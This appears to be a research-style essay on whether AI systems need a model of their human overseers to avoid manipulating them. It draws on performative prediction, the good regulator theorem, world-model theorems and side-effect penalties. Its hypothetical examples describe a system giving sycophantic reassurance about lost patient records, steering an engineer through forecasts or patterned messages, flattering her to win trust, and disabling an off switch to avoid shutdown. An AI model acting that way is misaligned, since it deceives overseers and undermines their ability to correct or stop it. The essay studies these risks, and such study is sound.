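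Shapira and colleagues then identified a tiny set of weights that support this deference in open models and set them to zero. The models deferred to users much less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appears between unaltered models. In tests where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%.

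Suppose the engineer tells the migration system that the missing records are surely test entries, and it agrees, although 400 of them belong to patients. If it agreed because it represents her as wanting reassurance, weakening that representation could help. But it may have agreed because it treated her message as evidence about the records. Removing its representation of her wishes would then leave her just as wrongly reassured. Training it to give her claims less weight might prevent this mistake, but it could then also ignore her when she correctly says that records are missing.

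## Can a system avoid influence that it cannot see?

Training can adapt a system's influence to people the system doesn't represent. A system can also change how people think even if its training never rewarded that change. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat a human world champion at the board game Go, and professionals then began to play differently. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move that KataGo rated best. The quality of play had improved little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began departing from known sequences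 of moves earlier in the game.

The Go players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point nearly every game is unlike any earlier one. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that seeing a program's reasoning process helped players improve.

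A Go program has to represent the board and the moves that might follow, but not what anyone believes about Go. By the path rule, it has an incentive to influence its opponent's reply, because the reply affects the result. But the habits that players form afterwards can't affect a finished game, so the program's influence on how professionals play is a side effect.

Few accounts of manipulation would cover this side effect. The program doesn't aim to change how professionals think, so Klenk, Baron and the trickery theorists wouldn't call this manipulation. Tarsney's account doesn't require an aim, but it does require that people make choices they wouldn't endorse if they were well informed. These players made better moves by a standard they already accepted. They would have had a stronger complaint if they had copied moves that only a machine can follow up properly, and lost more games.

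### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also influence the people it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic warning.

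Suppose the hospital has a small program that forecasts how likely the engineer is to stop each migration, so that the night staff can plan their shifts. The program sees only whether a migration is large or small and whether she stopped earlier ones. Without a forecast, she would stop 70% of large migrations. But she reads the forecast and takes it as a hint, so that

chance of a stop = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%).

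If the program forecasts 70%, she stops 74% of large migrations. The program retrains on the new records and forecasts 74%, and she then stops 74.8%. Further rounds bring both figures to 75%, where they stay. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable. The formula follows their example of a biased coin, but the numbers are invented, and small migrations are treated as the mirror image of large ones.

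The stable forecast isn't the one with the smallest error:

| Forecast for a large migration | Share she stops | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (smallest error) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The exaggerated forecast does best because it makes the engineer more predictable, which improves accuracy more than the exaggeration reduces it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning about people from steering them. Retraining on each new set of records involves only learning. To find the 83.3% forecast, the program would need an estimate of how the engineer's decisions respond to forecasts. Alternatively, its developers could try many forecasts and keep the most accurate program. Neither method requires a variable for her opinion.

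Most performative predictions aren't manipulation. The bank changes what the borrower can afford, and the traffic warning gives drivers a reason to take another road. The stable forecast is less clear. It leads the engineer to stop 5 more large migrations in every 100. If she would have let them run after checking the facts, this could be manipulation on Tarsney's account. It wouldn't be manipulation on Klenk's account if the program's only aim is to report how often she stops migrations. The exaggerated forecast is false and exists because of its effect on her, so it would be manipulation on Klenk's account too.

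A system that ignores its own influence can settle on a bad prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes one case in which the stable prediction is the same however strongly people respond to it, and another in which methods that look for a stable prediction settle on the one with the greatest error. The problem is harder to detect in the hospital's program. It forecasts 75%, and the engineer stops exactly 75%, so its records don't show that she would otherwise have stopped 70%. Somebody has to know or test what she would do without the forecast to discover the influence.

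### What the good regulator theorem proves

This suggests that reliably preventing an effect on someone requires a model of how the effect arises. The classic argument for a view of this kind is the good regulator theorem. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concluded that the theorem makes modelling compulsory for anyone who wants to control a complex system.

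In their set-up, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator responds with an action *R*, and *S* and *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. With a thermostat, for example, *S* is the weather, *R* is the heating and *Z* is the room's temperature. A regulator counts as successful if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

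The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. If it always took the action whose outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never varies its action in a way that changes the outcome.
2. It might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state.

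So the simplest successful regulator's action is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). In the theorem, "model" means only this function.

To see how little this requires, suppose the hospital wants the engineer to understand her reports, and that she is sometimes alert and sometimes tired:

| | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | understands | understands |
| Tired | understands | misunderstands |

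A program that always sends the short report gets the same outcome every time, so the outcome's entropy is zero. The program's action is also a constant function of the engineer's state. The program therefore counts as a model of her, even if it is a single template that contains nothing about her.

The conclusion changes if an alert engineer misunderstands short reports because they leave out details she would have used. No single report then works in both states, and the program needs information about her state to succeed. Whether a regulator needs information about a person therefore depends on whether the right action varies with that person's state.

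The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which is unrealistic when that state is a person's state of mind. Nor does low entropy guarantee a good outcome, since a program that always left the engineer confused would also produce zero entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) concludes that the result is a neat theorem about random variables and has little to do with models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem as inspiring but not immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

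### Two repairs

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds conditions that force a regulator to store something that deserves to be called a model. The regulator receives some information and has to store what it will need before it is given the problem to solve. It must store as little as possible while still making the best possible decision. If the later problems are varied enough, every difference in what the early information implies about the system will matter to at least one of them. The regulator then has to store exactly the probabilities that the early information gives to the system's possible states.

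Suppose the migration system learns on Monday that the engineer is covering for a sick colleague. On Friday it may have to report either a routine delay or a complicated loss of records, and her tiredness matters only for the second. Since the system doesn't know on Monday which report it will have to write, it has to remember what the news implies about her. It could forget this if it only ever had to report routine delays on Fridays.

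Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but treat the model as an observer's interpretation. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that go with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists change over time as the beliefs of a consistent reasoner would. The agent doesn't need to see its whole environment, so the result could cover a system that can't observe a person's mind.

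The interpretation may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with only one belief, that the door is in a position from which it will stay open, and that belief never changes as a detective's beliefs do with every clue. The short-report template resembles the doorstop. An observer could say that it "believes" the engineer is in a state in which short reports work, but no part of the template would change if she stopped understanding them. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always start by building a model.

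### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what a system must have learned if it makes good decisions even after its environment changes. They model the problem as a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. Each change is either an intervention that alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The system is told which change has occurred but is not retrained.

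They prove that if a system makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the whole causal structure behind its utility, along with all the probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they determine an approximate version that may omit weak causal links.

A small example shows how decisions can contain so much information. A system scores 1 if it sends a short report to a tired engineer or a long report to an alert one, and 0 otherwise. It can't see how tired she is, but she is tired on 30% of Fridays, so it sends long reports. An experimenter then tells the system that on a random share *q* of Fridays she will have worked a night shift and will certainly be tired. The chance that she is tired is now

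*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3.

The system should switch to short reports when this passes 0.5, which happens when *q* is about 0.29. Anyone who sees it switch there can calculate the 30% from that value. If the system switches at the right point for every such change, its policy must in effect contain the 30%, whether or not an inspector could find it in the code.

The theorem applies to almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, except a few finely balanced ones in which a variable never affects the best choice. One assumption is that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover a fixed template that works on everyone. Another is that the system's decision doesn't affect the environment, as in the example, where the report can't make the engineer tired. This assumption fails for an overseer's opinion, because reports change it. *Agents Robust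 to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

### Reaching many different goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, hold the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. They consider a system that can take as its goal any sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible system. Its choices between incompatible goals then reveal what it has learned about the probability of each step.

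Suppose the engineer asks for details after 30% of plain reports. The system must send ten plain reports and, for a given *k*, commit beforehand to the goal that she asks at most *k* times or the goal that she asks more than *k* times. The best choice is "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 3 or more. One way to estimate her rate of asking from these choices is to count the times the system chose "more than *k*", subtract a half and divide by the number of reports, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 reports, the switch comes at *k* = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The longer the task, the more precisely a successful system must have learned how she responds.

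In general, the estimate of a probability *P* differs from the true value by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *δ* measures how far the system may fall short of the best possible one. If *P* is 0.3 and the system succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 100 steps.

This proof also relies on restrictive assumptions: the environment has finitely many states, the system sees them all, the probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. Oversight can violate these assumptions, since an engineer's mind isn't fully visible and she may never regain trust in a system that has lied to her. Richens and colleagues also prove that a system that only has to reach its goal at the next step needs no such model, because its choices don't narrow down what any of the probabilities could be. Even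 a system with long-term goals can remain ignorant of rare events, and a rare reaction to a report might be the one that matters most to an overseer.

In their experiments, a simple agent learned to act in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from its choices. They stress that the theorem shows only that a system's policy contains a model, not that the system plans with it.

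In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for systems that do well on average, may act at random, and can't see the whole state of their environment. Such a system must remember any difference between past events that would clearly change one of the predictions its score depends on. If its score depends on whether the engineer can say on Friday how many records are missing, it may have to remember whether she read last week's report. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must represent a difference its goals never test. If its goals never test whether she has become afraid to press the button, the system can succeed without tracking her fear.

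### Protecting judgement, or having no reason to disturb it

All these results concern systems that succeed at a task under varying conditions, so they apply to a system whose task is to keep its overseer's judgement sound. If the migration system had to keep every engineer well informed, whether tired or alert, trusting or suspicious, no single report would work for all of them. To succeed reliably, the system would have to contain information about how each kind of engineer responds to each kind of report. This requires at least a state variable for the engineer and an estimate of how reports change it. Meeting Carey and Everitt's constraint that the overseer must be vigilant with probability 1 is a demanding task of this kind.

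The system might still not need a full psychological model. Under the theorems, it has to represent only what affects its success. For example, it could know that tired engineers misread long reports without knowing why.

The results don't apply to a system that merely has no reason to disturb the engineer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish removing a system's intention to affect a state from making it try to avoid affecting that state. A causally indifferent system calculates its score with the button held fixed. If her opinion can affect the migration only through the button, it makes no difference to that score, and Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the score. The system therefore doesn't need to represent her, just as AlphaGo didn't need to represent the profession. But it does nothing to protect her judgement, which stays sound only if it is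 stable enough to withstand the system's side effects.

The theorems are less reassuring about an ordinary migration system, which scores only if the engineer lets it finish, so her opinion affects its score. If the system does well with any engineer, even when her habits change, it must have learned a good deal about what makes her press the button. Designers who want to keep such a system from learning about people would have to accept that it fails when people change, or make its score independent of people's decisions.

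A designer has three main ways to protect the overseer's judgement without giving the system a model of the overseer, but each misses some kinds of influence.

### Leaving the model to the designer

The designer and the system can regulate the system's influence together. Designers can study how engineers read reports, find that short ones work for everybody, and install a template. They can also draw a causal influence diagram and remove the paths that run through a person's opinion. In both cases, the designers rather than the system have a model of the engineer.

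The designers' model describes the people and conditions the designers studied, so it misses influence that arises later. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess them well without experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A checklist from the old ward may fail. Similarly, the hospital might hire an engineer who takes a short report to mean nothing happened. The template would mislead her every Friday, and a system without a model of her could not notice.

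Designers can also leave an arrow out of their diagram. They might check how each report affects the engineer's opinion of the migration, but not whether a year of accurate reports leads her to stop looking at the database herself. If she did, her opinion would be correct until the first inaccurate report, which she could not recognise.

Richens and colleagues suggest that designers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer. The model could reveal influence that the designers had overlooked. But designers can extract a model of people's reactions only from an agent that is already good at achieving goals that depend on those reactions, so this approach would give up the protection that the agent's ignorance was supposed to provide.

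### Restricting what the system can express

Another option is to restrict the system's output so much that it has little room to manipulate anyone. Some safety proposals partly do this by favouring systems that only make predictions and never act. The migration system could be limited to outputting a single number, or statements that a program can check against the database.

This does rule out many kinds of manipulation. A system that can send only a figure, such as "400 records missing", can't flatter the engineer, appeal to her fear of the board or hide the losses in an appendix. If a program checks the figure, the system can't misstate it either. And if the system has to send the figure every Friday at nine, it can't choose when to tell her.

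But the forecasting program changes what she does even though it sends only a number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. In the hospital, forecasts between 50% and 100% could move the share of large migrations she stops from 70% to 80%. The hospital can estimate this range by trying different forecasts, without knowing why she responds.

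Checking the forecast against the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the engineer's response to the stable forecast makes it accurate. In a more extreme case, she might stop every migration with a forecast above 50% and let the rest run. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would then both be accurate, and whichever one the program sent would decide what happened. If the program were scored only on accuracy, both would score equally well, so the choice might depend on an accident of training. If the program had some other goal, it could control which migrations she stopped without ever making a false forecast.

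Checks also miss what people infer from a true statement. An engineer who sees "0 records missing" may conclude that the migration is going well even though half of the records are attached to the wrong patients. The designers could add a count of mismatched records, but they would only know to add it if they had some idea of what she infers from the first figure.

A system that can choose what to send has many options over time, even through a very narrow channel. If it sends one of two words every Friday for a year, it can produce 2⁵² different sequences, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Most would have no particular effect on the engineer, but training could select a pattern of warnings and reassurances that gradually leads her to ignore warnings. Checking each message separately wouldn't detect this.

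### Limiting side effects in general

The third option is to penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires, without listing the changes that matter. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the system a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the system compares how well it could achieve each goal after the action with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty is

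Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the system could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The system's reward is its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty, scaled to the situation. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. In tests on small grid maps, as few as five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, even though none of them described the side effects that the researchers had in mind.

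The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, a system that expected a shutdown could avoid the shutdown without penalty, because staying on would increase what it could achieve. The penalty can therefore detect some influence on an overseer without a model of her mind. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to be running next week. The engineer again presses the button with probability 0.4 after a plain report and 0.1 after a soothing report or no report.

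| Action | Chance of still running | Penalty if the baseline is no report | Penalty if the baseline is a plain report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Soothing report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plain report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the baseline is the plain report, the penalty discourages both the soothing report and silence. But the standard baseline is doing nothing, and under that baseline the penalty applies to the plain report, because it makes the engineer more likely to act. For the penalty to be useful, the designers have to decide in advance which report leaves her judgement in its proper state.

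The penalty also misses any change in a person that doesn't affect how well the system can achieve the auxiliary goals. One of the grid maps includes a person the agent is supposed to avoid bumping into. This person has a position but no beliefs, so no goal drawn at random from the map's states could depend on what the person believes. In the hospital, a report might convince the engineer that a colleague had lost the records. If this didn't change the chance of a press or anything else the system could achieve, the penalty would be zero. The designers could add goals that depend on her beliefs, but the system would then need state variables for those beliefs.

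Slow influence is hard to detect too. The simple version of the method failed a test in which the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step, when the only auxiliary goal is to stay on and each later step counts for slightly less than the one before. With the discount from their experiments, the ability to stay on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

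A system that wins an engineer's trust over ten Fridays could benefit from the same loophole. Each flattering remark would carry only a small penalty, because the system could put it off for a week and lose little. To address this, Turner and colleagues predict several steps ahead and compare the results of acting with those of continuing to do nothing. Here, someone would have to predict how the engineer's trust develops over ten weeks with and without the flattery, which requires a model of the engineer.

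*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by allowing other measures of impact and adjusting the strength of the penalty while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For this guarantee to protect the engineer's judgement, the hospital would have to count her false beliefs among the undesirable outcomes, and somebody would have to find out what she believes.
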